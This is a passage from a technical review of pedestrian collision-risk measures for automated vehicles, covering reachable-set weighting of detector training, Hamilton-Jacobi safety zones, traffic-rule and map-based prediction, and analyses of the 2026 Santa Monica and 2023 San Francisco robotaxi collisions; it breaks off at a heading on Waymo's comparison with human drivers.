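The usual settings are α = 0.25 and γ = 2. The factor (1 − p)^γ shrinks the penalty for boxes that the network already classifies well, so that thousands of easy examples do not drown out the hard ones. Lyssenko and colleagues subtract the pedestrian's score from the exponent:

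FLκ = −α(1 − p)^(γ − κ) log p

With κ = 0, the loss does not change. For the standing woman with κ = 0.57, suppose the network gives p = 0.3. The ordinary loss is 0.25 × 0.7² × 1.204 = 0.147. With the exponent lowered to 1.43, it is 0.181, or 23% more. With the highest possible score, κ = 1, it would be 0.211.

The change multiplies the penalty by 1/(1 − p)^κ, which is close to 1 when p is close to 0. If the network assigns a person a probability of only p = 0.01, the penalty grows by at most 1%. The largest absolute increase, for a score of 1, comes at p of about 0.24. The new loss therefore puts most of its extra weight on people whom the network detects with partial confidence and very little on those to whom it assigns almost no probability.

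### Results on nuScenes

Lyssenko and colleagues first trained both detectors on a related set of labelled images, then on nuScenes with the new loss for about four passes through the data. They used only the front camera. For the evaluation, they called a pedestrian critical if her TTC was below 1.7 s and she was within 20 m. They assume a car needs 1.7 s to brake from the urban speed limit of 30 mph (13.3 m/s), which corresponds to a deceleration of about 7.8 m/s². By the formula v/(2a), the car would have to start braking at a TTC of 0.85 s at the latest, so the 1.7 s limit leaves about another 0.85 s for detection and brake build-up.

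Of roughly 7,600 pedestrians in the validation data, 159 were critical. The next table gives the recall on these 159, the number of people this represents, and the precision over all pedestrians.

| Loss used in training | RetinaNet: recall (found of 159) | RetinaNet: precision | FCOS: recall (found of 159) | FCOS: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.881 (140) | 0.782 | 0.918 (146) | 0.316 |
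| γ = 1 for everything | 0.899 (143) | 0.830 | 0.830 (132) | 0.320 |
| combined score κ | 0.906 (144) | 0.778 | 0.950 (151) | 0.322 |
| TTC part only | 0.918 (146) | 0.741 | 0.925 (147) | 0.315 |
| distance part only | 0.906 (144) | 0.721 | 0.950 (151) | 0.291 |

The combined score raised recall on critical pedestrians from 0.881 to 0.906 for RetinaNet and from 0.918 to 0.950 for FCOS. That is four more of the 159 cases for RetinaNet and five more for FCOS. The number of different people may be smaller, since nuScenes labels each scene every half second and the same pedestrian can appear in several images. With 159 cases, the random error of a recall near 0.9 is about 2.4 percentage points, close to the size of both gains. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both losses were tested on the same people, but the paper reports no repeated training runs to show how much recall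 varies by chance.

Average precision, the standard summary of a detector's precision at different levels of recall, fell by only 0.1 points for RetinaNet and 0.2 for FCOS. When the exponent was instead lowered for everything, FCOS missed 14 more critical pedestrians than with the ordinary loss. Lyssenko and colleagues also checked whether FCOS had improved only on people who were easy to see. Its recall on critical pedestrians rose in all four visibility classes of nuScenes, though each class contains only a fraction of the 159.

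The comparison with distance is less favourable to the reachable sets. Trained on the distance part alone, FCOS found as many critical pedestrians as with the combined score, and about ten more of the 1,126 people who were within 20 m but had a longer TTC. RetinaNet found two more people with the TTC part alone. Lyssenko and colleagues conclude that distance can be a reasonable proxy during training, depending on the detector. Since every critical pedestrian is within 20 m by definition, a distance weight boosts all 159 without calculating reachable sets. However, the combined score gave both detectors higher precision than either part alone.

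Nobody knows how many of the extra false detections appeared in front of the car. Lyssenko and colleagues could not compute a TTC for them, because a box with no pedestrian in it has no true position, and they leave this for future work. With FCOS, about two out of three pedestrian boxes were false under every loss, which would be a serious problem if the car braked for them.

All the TTC values are computed from annotated positions and velocities, not from estimates made on board. This suits training and grading, which need to identify who was in danger whether or not the car detected them. The score cannot serve as a warning, because the car has no position for a pedestrian it has missed and therefore no reachable set. The nuScenes labels also omit objects with no lidar or radar returns, so the recall figures exclude pedestrians who are fully hidden at that moment.

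Reachable sets can also be computed on board a vehicle. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) describes a test car that detected and tracked a pedestrian with its own sensors, predicted her movement and computed reachable sets 3 s ahead in less than 0.1 s on average. The car did not brake for a person walking beside the lane, but braked for one it predicted would cross. These two encounters, staged on a test track, show that the calculation is fast enough, but they do not establish how often it is right.

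### Hamilton-Jacobi safety zones

Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, describe the ego vehicle and one other road user by five numbers: their relative position in two directions, their relative heading and their two speeds. They take all combinations in which the outlines touch and work backwards to find every combination that could lead to one of these within a given time. The combinations they find form the safety zone, and a road user inside it is critical.

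The calculation uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. It assigns each combination of the five numbers a value V, the smallest distance the two could bring about between their outlines in the time available, which is negative if the outlines overlap. A collision is possible wherever V is below zero. An equation describes how V changes as the time available grows, and a computer solves it on a grid of 7.2 million points. This took 228 s and had to be done only once. Looking up one road user afterwards took 4.5 ms.

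Topan and colleagues object to measures that fix in advance what each party will do. A measure that assumes both cars brake in a straight line may classify an encounter as safe even though the cars would collide if they swerved. In their method, both parties can act and react at every moment. The ego vehicle may do anything for 0.5 s, then brakes at 3.5 m/s² while steering freely until it stops. The other vehicle may accelerate or brake at up to 4.5 m/s² and steer up to 10 degrees either way throughout.

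They also let both parties steer toward the collision, so the ability to react adds nothing, because neither has to respond to an evasive move by the other. A collision is possible exactly when the two reachable sets overlap at some instant, which is the criterion Lyssenko and colleagues use. With the same limits on motion and the same time horizon, the two methods would flag the same people. However, the Bosch and Munich version holds the ego vehicle to its lane and speed, while NVIDIA's makes it brake and lets it steer anywhere.

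Reactions matter in the variant that Topan and colleagues mention but do not use, in which the ego vehicle tries to avoid the collision. In the crossing example, a car that immediately brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 6.25 m. Even if the woman then hurries toward it at 2.8 m/s, she can reach it before it stops only if it was within about 8.6 m of her when it began to brake. At 30 m she would not be critical. Avoidance is the wrong assumption for judging a detector, however, because a car cannot avoid someone it has not detected.

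The experiment covered only false detections of vehicles, which might make the car brake unnecessarily. A detector running on nuScenes produced 4,644 of them. The safety zone classed 35 as critical, while a circle around the car with the radius of its stopping distance (plus an allowance for its size) classed 305. Thirteen of the 35 lay outside the circle. The zone is smaller overall but still includes cases that the circle misses, such as a vehicle further away that could drive into the car's path. Topan and colleagues name pedestrians and missed detections as possible extensions. The reduction in critical detections would probably be smaller for pedestrians, because much of it comes from the fact that cars, unlike pedestrians, cannot move sideways.

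In a later paper from the same group, *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* (2023), Topan, Chen and colleagues write that the zones are typically larger than necessary, and shrink them by up to 76% by accounting for the ego vehicle's current manoeuvre. This resembles the step from free steering to a planned path.

The avoiding variant is used for emergency steering and braking. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) estimates the states from which a car approaching a stationary obstacle can no longer avoid it. This unsafe set grows ahead of the obstacle as the car goes faster. The state has six dimensions, near the limit of what a grid can handle, so the method learns the set from recordings of a real car driven to its limits. This approximation loses some of the certainty that makes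 reachability attractive.

### Whether everyone becomes critical

A pedestrian's reachable set grows with the look-ahead time, so a long enough horizon arguably makes every person on the street critical. As a test, the next table gives the furthest points at which a pedestrian can stand and still have a TTC below the threshold, for a car at 10 m/s and pedestrians who may move in any direction at up to 2.8 m/s.

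| TTC threshold | Furthest ahead of the bumper | Furthest to either side of the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 13 m | 4.1 m |
| 1.7 s | 22 m | 6.1 m |
| 3.0 s | 39 m | 9.7 m |
| 4.0 s | 52 m | 12.5 m |

At 4 s the objection holds. The zone is up to 25 m wide, enough to cover both pavements of most city streets. At 1.7 s it covers the lane, the neighbouring lane and the pavement next to the car. The woman standing 4 m from the centre line and everyone else waiting at the same bus stop become critical when the car is about 20 m away.

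The assumed limits on pedestrian motion matter as much as the TTC threshold. If standing pedestrians are assumed to accelerate at no more than 1 m/s², only those within 2.7 m of the centre line can have a TTC below 1.7 s, which excludes the people in the bus queue. But a child who dashes into the road can accelerate faster. Even a maximum speed of 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) is not a true worst case, because a sizeable minority of the pedestrians in the reconstructed German crashes were probably moving faster.

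In the nuScenes data, the combined thresholds of 1.7 s and 20 m flagged 2.1% of all pedestrians and 12% of the 1,285 within 20 m. The share is low partly because of the method's blind spot: cars in cities often move slowly or stand still, and the method then gives even the nearest pedestrians a long TTC. How many of the other 1,126 were safe, and how many went unflagged only because the car was slow or stationary, cannot be determined from the data.

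Over-flagging matters less when testing a detector than when training one. In testing, an oversized zone only makes the test stricter than necessary, and Topan and colleagues argue on these grounds that caution does little harm. In training, if every pedestrian gets a high weight, the weights no longer prioritise any of them.

The consequences for driving are much more severe. Suppose a car must never be in a position where a pedestrian could step in front of it too late for it to stop. The woman 4 m from the centre line needs 0.96 s to get into its path at 2.8 m/s. If the car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it may pass her at no more than about 27 km/h, even ignoring the possibility that she walks toward it. If she stands 2.5 m from the centre line, close to the kerb, she needs only 0.43 s, which is less than the car's reaction time, so no speed satisfies the rule. A car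 following this rule could not drive down an ordinary shopping street.

Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, illustrate the same problem at a zebra crossing, where a conventional set for one pedestrian is so large that two approaching vehicles both have to wait. They instead build the set from recorded movements of people behaving the same way. The software cuts past trajectories into short pieces and labels each with a behaviour. For a new pedestrian, it keeps the pieces with the same label that began near her estimated position with a similar heading. The spread of velocities in these pieces sets the limits on her motion. To account for sensor uncertainty, the calculation starts from an area where she may be rather than a single point.

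On recorded pedestrians, the resulting sets were smaller than conventional ones. Söderlund and colleagues prove that these sets still contain every position a pedestrian can reach, provided that the software has identified her behaviour correctly and the recorded data cover the full range of velocities she might choose. If the software classifies her as waiting and she steps out, the guarantee no longer holds. Traffic rules can also shrink the sets, but the smaller sets are reliable only if the pedestrian obeys the rules.

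## Maps, traffic rules and pedestrian intention

A map can show that a pedestrian walking along the pavement is about to reach a zebra crossing, and a camera that detects where she is looking can help show whether she has noticed the car. Her position and velocity alone show neither. Developers use this context to narrow the forecast of where she will go, so that the car reacts to fewer people who were not going to cross. But the narrower forecast can miss a pedestrian who does not behave as the context suggests. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

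### How far ahead a forecast must reach

Emergency braking needs a forecast of about one second, but a car that slows gently for pedestrians needs one of several seconds. In *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving*, Herman, Wagner and colleagues (2020) at Bosch derived this requirement from human drivers, using 74 hours of city traffic they recorded in southern Germany. They found 2,238 cases of someone crossing in front of the test car. For each, they measured the smallest time gap (the car's distance divided by its speed) while the pedestrian was in a 3 m wide corridor ahead of the car. The median was 2.84 s, and a quarter of the gaps were below 2.09 s. In one case the driver braked lightly and kept the gap above about 2 s, whereas at constant speed it would have fallen to 0.5 s.

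Herman and colleagues propose that an automated car keep a zone extending 3 s ahead of it (25 m at 30 km/h) free of pedestrians, and slow down if it predicts that someone will enter the zone. More than half of the recorded crossings had a gap smaller than 3 s, so the rule is more cautious than the typical driver in the sample. It requires a forecast of at least 3 s. They accept more false alarms at longer horizons because a false alarm several seconds ahead leads only to light braking. The accepted rates are their own judgement.

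The next table gives the share of pedestrians entering the zone that the neural network predicted at these rates, depending on the information it received.

| Information | 1 s ahead | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted false-positive rate | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Past movement only | 96.1% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Movement and map | 97.9% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Movement, map, distance to the car, head and body direction | 98.5% | 93.5% | 92.7% | 93.3% |

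At a prediction horizon of 4 s, the map roughly halves the share of pedestrians the network misses, from 17.4% to 8.8%. At 1 s, it improves the result by less than two percentage points, and it gives no significant gain when the network already has the pedestrian's facing direction as input. Maps therefore help more with anticipating pedestrians than with emergency braking.

These results come from favourable conditions. Herman and colleagues drew the maps by hand from aerial photographs accurate to about 10 cm, and left out pedestrians at traffic lights. About 40% of the crossing pedestrians were actors instructed to vary their routes and behaviour realistically. The test set contained 500 tracks.

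### Traffic rules as limits on a reachable set

A neural network learns from recordings how a map affects people's movements. Koschi, Pek and colleagues (2018) instead express this effect as rules in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*. They start from a pedestrian's reachable set, the area she can physically get to, and remove the places where she is not supposed to be under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 international treaty.

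The software assumes that a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 0.6 m/s² and moves no faster than 2.0 m/s. If the sensors measure a higher value, the software raises that limit to just above it. The software also assumes that the pedestrian follows four traffic rules, which rely on a map that divides the ground into pavement, crossings and the rest of the roadway. It cancels each rule separately once the pedestrian breaks it or can no longer follow it.

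| Rule | What cancels it | What the set then also includes |
|---|---|---|
| She uses only crossings where she has priority, such as a zebra crossing or a green light | She is already on a crossing without priority, or is crossing elsewhere | All crossings |
| Away from crossings, she stops before the roadway | She can no longer stop in time | A circle as large as the distance she needs to stop, plus her body radius |
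| She does not cross away from crossings | She cannot stop within that circle either, or is already far into the road | A corridor 2 m wide, straight across the road |
| She does not walk along the edge of the roadway | Any part of her is on the roadway | A strip 1 m wide along the kerb |

*SPOT*, CommonRoad's public software tool for these predictions, works the same way for all road users. As soon as it detects a violation by one of them, it removes assumptions for that road user alone, which enlarges the predicted area and leaves the car less room.

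In the earlier crossing example, the car drives at 10 m/s and the woman is 30 m ahead and 4 m from its centre line. Suppose the kerb is 2.1 m from the centre line, so she is 1.9 m behind the kerb and the side of the car will pass 1.1 m from the kerb. If she stands still, all four rules hold and her reachable-set TTC is infinite, compared with 2.4 to 2.7 s without the rules.

If she walks toward the road at 1.5 m/s, she needs 1.5²/(2 × 0.6) = 1.9 m to stop. Adding her body radius of 0.35 m gives 2.2 m, more than the 1.9 m she has, so the software cancels the rule that she stops before the roadway. The circle around her reaches 0.3 m into the road but does not reach the car's path until half a second later, when her TTC becomes finite, about 2.5 s before impact. Braking at 8 m/s², the car can still stop if it starts about 0.6 s before impact. In this case, the rules remove the false alarm for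 the bystander and still leave ample time to brake for the person who crosses.

Measurement error can delay the rule's cancellation. The rule holds as long as the pedestrian could still stop if she were moving at the slowest speed consistent with the measurement. In the recordings that Koschi and colleagues used, the margin of error for speed ranged from 0.21 to 1.5 m/s. With the largest margin, a woman measured at 1.5 m/s might be standing still, so the rule would hold until she was at the kerb or beyond it.

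Koschi and colleagues show the cancellation on one recorded pedestrian. When he had just stepped onto the road at 1.40 m/s, the software predicted that he would stop or stay near the edge. Half a second and one step later, he was walking at 1.58 m/s and the software predicted that he would cross. For a car in the nearest lane, the first prediction may be enough to make TTC finite, because the circle covers part of that lane. For a car in the far lane, TTC stays infinite until the second prediction. At 50 km/h, the car covers 7 m in that half second.

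In a simulation, a car approached a crossing at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h) while a pedestrian facing a red light walked toward it. Once she had stepped onto the crossing, the car could avoid her only by swerving into the next lane. At 12.5 m/s, less than 5 km/h slower, it could also have stopped. It is therefore useful to predict early that someone may break a rule, even if the car slows only a little in response.

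The evidence that the sets contain real pedestrians covers only the set based on physical limits. Koschi and colleagues made 2 s predictions for 11 pedestrians recorded from a moving car and 389 in a public video dataset from Zurich, and every recorded position lay inside the physical set. They tested only people who were walking, and wide error margins make this result easier to achieve. They did not measure how often the smaller, rule-based set contained the pedestrian, which matters more for safety.

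In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) tested a later version on public roads near Munich. The software limited a pedestrian's acceleration, now to 1.0 m/s², and speed to 2.0 m/s. Over four drives of 17 km each, it had to raise the acceleration limit in 6.9% of 15,650 pedestrian predictions and the speed limit in 5.8%. The raised limits averaged 2.2 m/s² and 3.4 m/s. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations of their assumptions, across all road users, to measurement error or an incomplete map, and the rest to people who actually exceeded the limits. The car did not use the predictions while driving; the researchers planned its responses afterwards from the recordings.

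### TTC histories and crossing zones at one intersection

Avineri and colleagues wrote no rules about where pedestrians may go. Their neural network receives three kinds of information about each pedestrian at the Aachen intersection, at eight moments 0.2 s apart:

- her position
- nine TTC values, one for each nearby vehicle
- four yes-or-no indicators, one for each crossing zone: the zebra crossing and three places where people cross informally

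At most one indicator is "yes" at a time, and all four are "no" when the pedestrian is outside the zones. Avineri and colleagues drew the zones by hand, based on the layout and where they saw people walk. The zones therefore include places where people cross without a marked crossing, which a map of traffic rules would leave out. But an indicator doesn't change until the pedestrian enters its zone, and the zones must be drawn again for every new intersection.

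The TTC values are calculated in two dimensions, using the outlines of both road users. If a vehicle and the pedestrian are not on a collision course, the infinite TTC is replaced with a large fixed number. If there are fewer than nine vehicles, the empty places are filled with zeros, so an empty place has the same value as a vehicle touching the pedestrian.

Feeding all 15 numbers per moment directly into the network raised the forecast's average error over the next 2.4 s from 0.21 to 1.56 m. The mixture of very large numbers and misleading zeros may have contributed, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. A second design, which does work, compresses the whole TTC history (72 numbers) into two numbers and the zone history (32 numbers) into another two, and adds these four to the position at each moment.

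Avineri and colleagues also changed the training loss to increase the penalty by 20% for any error of more than 1 m in either direction on the ground. The table lists the two changes separately. Its last two columns show how many of the 59,095 test samples had a large error.

| Loss | Information | Average error | Error after 2.4 s | Average error above 1 m | Error after 2.4 s above 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
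| Ordinary | position only | 0.210 m | 0.550 m | 247 | 7,521 |
| Ordinary | position, TTC and zones | 0.205 m | 0.545 m | 213 | 7,271 |
| New | position only | 0.190 m | 0.503 m | 161 | 6,033 |
| New | position, TTC and zones | 0.184 m | 0.491 m | 107 | 5,655 |

The new loss lowers the average error by 2.0 cm, and the added context lowers it by a further 0.6 cm. More than three quarters of the total improvement therefore comes from the new loss, which is unrelated to TTC or crossing zones.

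The context helps more with large errors. With the new loss, it reduces the number of samples with an average error above 1 m by a third, from 161 to 107. But the samples overlap heavily, since each starts 0.2 s after the one before, and they come from at most about 420 people. The reduction of 54 samples could therefore come from a handful of pedestrians. After 2.4 s, the forecast is still more than 1 m off in almost one sample in ten.

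The comparison also does not show which part of the context helped, because Avineri and colleagues added TTC and zones together. The network that uses them also has a different structure from the one that doesn't. The new loss was tuned on the network with context, which may slightly favour that network. An average over all pedestrians includes many who are walking along a pavement, for whom context adds little. A test on people about to enter the road, like the one Herman and colleagues used, would be more informative about safety.

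### Whether driver and pedestrian have seen each other

People usually stop at the kerb if they have noticed an approaching car, and drivers usually brake for a pedestrian who hasn't noticed them. Roth, Stapel and colleagues (2022), in *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation*, built both tendencies into a warning system for a human-driven car.

One model assumes that the pedestrian either walks at constant velocity or stands still, and that the car either drives at constant velocity or brakes. The probability that the pedestrian stops depends on whether she is near the kerb, whether she has seen the car and whether the two are on a collision course. The probability that the car brakes depends on the corresponding factors for the driver. Since a camera cannot observe awareness directly, the model infers it from the direction of the pedestrian's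 head and of the driver's head or eyes. Once either has seen the other, the model assumes that person remains aware. It then uses the predicted positions and their uncertainty to calculate the probability that the pedestrian and the car will overlap at a given time.

Roth and colleagues staged 93 encounters on two empty public roads, with four drivers and four pedestrians. The car drove at about 20 km/h. The researchers told each participant whether to look at the other, which produced nine scenarios of 8 to 20 encounters each. In two scenarios the driver stopped in time, but the researchers replaced the car's braking with constant speed in the data, so the recorded outcome is a collision.

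One study compared models by the share of collision moments each flagged when it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless moments. Up to 0.75 s ahead, every model with context flagged nearly all collision moments. At 1.5 s ahead, a model using only the pedestrian's context flagged 18%, and one that also used the car's position and the driver's gaze flagged 27%. At 2 s, the share fell toward 10%. Models without context did clearly worse.

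Even the best model missed almost three quarters of the collision moments at 1.5 s. The gain of nine percentage points also rests on few cases, since the two collision scenarios contain at most 40 encounters. The misses at 1.5 s matter little at the tested speed of 20 km/h. A car braking at 8 m/s² from that speed can still stop if it starts 0.35 s before it would otherwise hit the pedestrian, or about 0.55 s if we include the time the brakes need to build up force. By the same calculation, a reliable forecast of 0.75 s is enough up to just over 30 km/h. Faster cars need a longer forecast, and the study did not test them.

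Modeling awareness mainly reduced false alarms. In one encounter, the driver had seen the pedestrian and braked. For 1.5 s ahead, the constant-velocity model estimated a collision risk of up to 66%, while the model with full context estimated less than 10%. An automated vehicle doesn't need the driver's half of the model because its planned path already specifies whether it will brake, but the pedestrian's half is still useful.

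### Pedestrians who do not follow the pattern

Roth and colleagues also staged a scenario, kept out of the training data, in which the pedestrian saw the car and crossed anyway. All the models with context predicted her path worse than the models without it, because they predicted that she would stop. The errors stayed moderate because the models also used her measured positions, which corrected the predictions as she kept walking. That correction takes time, however, and a forecast 1.5 s ahead is useful only if it is correct before she steps out.

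Habibi, Jaipuria and How (2018), in *Context-Aware Pedestrian Motion Prediction In Urban Intersections*, added the distance to the kerb and the state of the pedestrian light to a prediction model. Accuracy improved by 12.5%, and the spread of predicted paths became 2.65 times smaller. A narrower spread helps a car that would otherwise brake for everyone near the kerb, but it is more likely to leave out the path of someone who crosses against the light.

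In a similar example from Herman and colleagues, a pedestrian walks along a pavement toward a zebra crossing, and adding the map shifts the forecast toward the crossing. Because the probabilities must add up to one, this leaves less probability for everything else, including stepping into the road 10 m before the crossing.

According to a European Commission report cited by Roth and colleagues, more than half of the serious crashes between vehicles and pedestrians happen away from marked crossings with a defined right of way. A method could therefore perform better on average but worse where most serious crashes happen. Neither Herman and colleagues nor Avineri and colleagues report errors separately for people who cross away from such crossings, so their averages cannot rule this out.

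Koschi and Althoff argue that traffic rules are worth using because a guarantee that assumes people obey the law is better than none. They want the automated vehicle never to cause an accident, which is a weaker aim than avoiding every accident it can. The difference is large for pedestrians, because a person who breaks a rule is still the one who gets hurt. Cancelling each rule when a pedestrian breaks it answers part of this objection, if the software detects the violation while the car can still stop. Koschi and colleagues also suggest that a developer could cancel the rules in advance for some people, such as a child playing beside the road.

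### Outdated and incorrect maps

All the methods that use a map assume it is correct. *Trust, but Verify* (2022) gives real examples of maps that were wrong, including some that still showed crosswalks that had been removed from the road. The researchers divided cities into 30 m by 30 m squares and compared the map with five months of data from a fleet of vehicles. The probability that a vehicle entering a square would find a changed crosswalk or lane layout was about 0.0055%.

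One square in 18,000 has changed, or roughly one for every 540 km of driving. A single car would seldom meet one, but a fleet of 100 cars each driving 200 km a day would meet about 37 a day. Many of these would be lane changes that don't affect pedestrians. The rate also depends on how often the operator updates the map. According to *Mind the map!* (2023), painted crossings move fairly often, and some maps may be updated only every few years.

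If the map still shows a crosswalk that has been removed, the software predicts that people will cross there, and the car may slow down for someone who is only waiting. If a new crosswalk is missing from the map, the software predicts that people will stop at the kerb.

A woman stands at the kerb in front of a new zebra crossing, and a car predicts where she could go using the rules of Koschi and colleagues. As before, the car drives at 10 m/s and will pass 1.1 m from the kerb. If the crossing is on the map, the software gives her priority, and her reachable set already overlaps the car's path when the car is 3 s away, so the car can slow down early. If the crossing is missing from the map, her TTC is infinite while she stands still. If she then starts walking when the car is 1.6 s away, accelerating at 1 m/s², she will step in front of it just before it arrives. Even with perfect measurements,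 the software takes about a second to cancel enough rules for her reachable set to extend into the car's path. The car then has 0.6 s left, or 5.9 m, and needs 6.25 m to stop.

Maps can also be wrong from the start. *APE* (2023), a dataset of pedestrian paths, reports that mapping for pedestrians is incomplete or missing in many places, while roads for cars are extensively mapped. Even its trained mappers made errors, such as placing the edge of a kerb in the middle of the road. *End-to-End Deep Structured Models for Drawing Crosswalks* (2020) describes an automatic system that drew crosswalks where there were none in 5.7% of cases, because its training images all contained one. Retraining with images of roads without crosswalks cut the rate to 0.04%, but poor paint remained one of the main causes of failure.

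Researchers have little real data for testing the effect of such errors. According to *M3TR* (2024), a paper on repairing outdated maps, real changes are rare in public datasets and lack detailed labels, so most outdated maps in experiments are artificial. *Mind the map!* creates them by deleting half of the pedestrian crossings from a correct map, adding a few false ones and distorting the result slightly. Researchers could test a pedestrian forecast in the same way, by running it with both the correct and the damaged map and counting the people it misses only with the damaged one.

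Missing map data can also make a car too cautious. In road tests by Koschi and Althoff, the map had no lane for one cyclist and did not show who had priority at a junction. The software therefore assumed that the cyclist could go anywhere and that an oncoming car could turn across the test car's path, so it found no safe path for the test car.

Hidden pedestrians are harder to account for. Koschi and Althoff have the software assume that there may be a pedestrian wherever a mapped pavement or crossing runs out of the sensors' view, moving in any direction at up to 2 m/s. Developers can add other places, such as doors. At a mapped crossing, the software assumes this pedestrian may step into the road, so the car has to slow down. If the crossing is missing from the map, the software assumes she stays on the pavement, like everyone else. It can cancel a rule only for someone it has detected,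 so the rule still applies to a real person behind a parked van until she comes into view.

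## Two robotaxi collisions in which the pedestrian's position was missing or wrong

Every measure described so far is calculated from the pedestrian's position. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a girl whom its sensors could not detect until she ran out from between two stopped cars. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and drove on after its software lost track of her and placed her beside the taxi when she was in front of it.

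### Santa Monica, January 2026

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, draws on video from the taxi and a school camera. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, the taxi, a Jaguar SUV, had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and was driving north along 24th Street with nobody on board. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car, went to its front and quickly crossed the road between it and a Chevrolet Suburban.

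The taxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) on a dry road in daylight. The limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 m earlier. The taxi braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The NTSB gives no speed at contact, but Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts it at under 6 mph (10 km/h).

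According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a defect investigation five days after the collision, the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue of waiting cars. The queue is a harder case for prediction, because it has a gap every few metres and a child could come out of any of them. Police said she entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

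The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, and whether Waymo's vehicles keep to the speed limits there.

### Why a hidden pedestrian has no TTC

Before the girl came out from between the cars, the software had no position for her, so it could not compute a TTC. A missing TTC has the same effect on a planner as an infinite one, because neither gives it a reason to brake. The German and Swedish crash data showed that obstructions like this one are common.

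The first detection gave the pedestrian's position but not her velocity, so calculating a constant-velocity TTC would have required a second detection or the assumption that she was standing still. A reachable set requires only her position and assumed limits on her movement, so it gives a short TTC as soon as she is detected.

Waymo writes that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, but it does not give the distance, so this is a rough estimate from the speeds. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 8 m/s² takes 3.2 m, and half a second of delay before the brakes act adds 3.8 m. On these assumptions, the taxi was about 7 m from her when she came into view, and her TTC was 0.9 s. Stopping from 17 mph would have taken 7.4 m, less than half a metre more than the taxi had. At 16 mph, with the same distance and reaction, it would have stopped just in front of her.

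The girl had also almost got across. She came from the taxi's left, and its right corner hit her. At 2.5 m/s she needed roughly another quarter of a second to clear the front of the car, so slightly earlier braking or a slightly lower speed would have helped, both by shortening the stopping distance and by giving her more time.

### A safe speed past a parked car

A car can allow for people it cannot see by driving slowly enough to stop for anyone who steps out from behind a parked car. The safe speed depends on the sideways gap g between the two cars, the person's speed w, the delay t before the brakes act, and the deceleration a.

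She needs g/w seconds to get from the edge of the parked car into the path of the moving one. If the moving car would pass her line sooner than that, its front cannot hit her, though she may run into its side. The worst position for the car is therefore exactly g/w seconds away, at a distance of v·g/w. To stop within that distance it needs

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ v·g/w, which gives v ≤ 2a(g/w − t)

With a gap of 1 m, a child walking at 1.4 m/s, a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the highest safe speed is 16 × (0.71 − 0.5) = 3.4 m/s, or 12 km/h. The next table gives the highest safe speed for other walking speeds and gaps.

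| Speed of the person | Safe speed with a 1 m gap | Safe speed with a 2 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s (walking) | 12 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 2.0 m/s (hurrying) | none | 29 km/h |
| 3.0 m/s (running) | none | 10 km/h |

"None" means that she reaches the car's path before its brakes take effect. An extra metre of room helps more than any reduction in speed, but the car may not have that room on a narrow street with a queue on one side and parked cars on the other.

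Most people would accept such low speeds outside a school at 8:30 in the morning, but few would accept them on every residential street all day. Slowing also helps when it does not prevent the collision, because impact energy grows with the square of the speed. At 6 mph it is about an eighth of what it is at 17 mph.

### Predicting people who may be there

The formula only helps if the software can determine where to apply it. Koschi and Althoff's software does this by placing imaginary pedestrians wherever a mapped pavement or crossing runs out of view. The planner treats the reachable sets of these pedestrians like those of real ones. As the car moves forward and reveals more of the hidden area, the software drops the parts that turn out to be empty.

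With its traffic rules applied, this method would probably not have slowed the taxi in Santa Monica. The girl was not at a crossing, so the software would have assumed that anyone hidden behind the queue would stay on the pavement. To account for her, a developer would have had to drop that assumption in advance for the whole street, for instance near schools at drop-off time, and start a set in every gap between the waiting cars. The 2 m/s limit on pedestrian speed might also have been too low for a child in a hurry.

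A car can also be built to respond better once the pedestrian appears. *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test vehicle designed for late detections, which leave only a short and uncertain track. Its software predicts a range of possible positions, each with a probability, instead of a single path. When it predicts a collision, it generates several braking and steering manoeuvres and picks the option with the lowest estimated risk, which may be to carry on as before. It steers only within the lane. If a collision is unavoidable, steering may turn a frontal impact into a glancing one.

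In tests with a real vehicle, emergency steering avoided some collisions that braking alone would not have. But the system acts only on pedestrians it has detected, and a human controlled the speed until then, so it doesn't address how fast the car should approach an obstruction. It's not clear that steering would have helped in Santa Monica, because a taxi that swerved instead of braking would have reached the girl sooner, when she was nearer the middle of its front.

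### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

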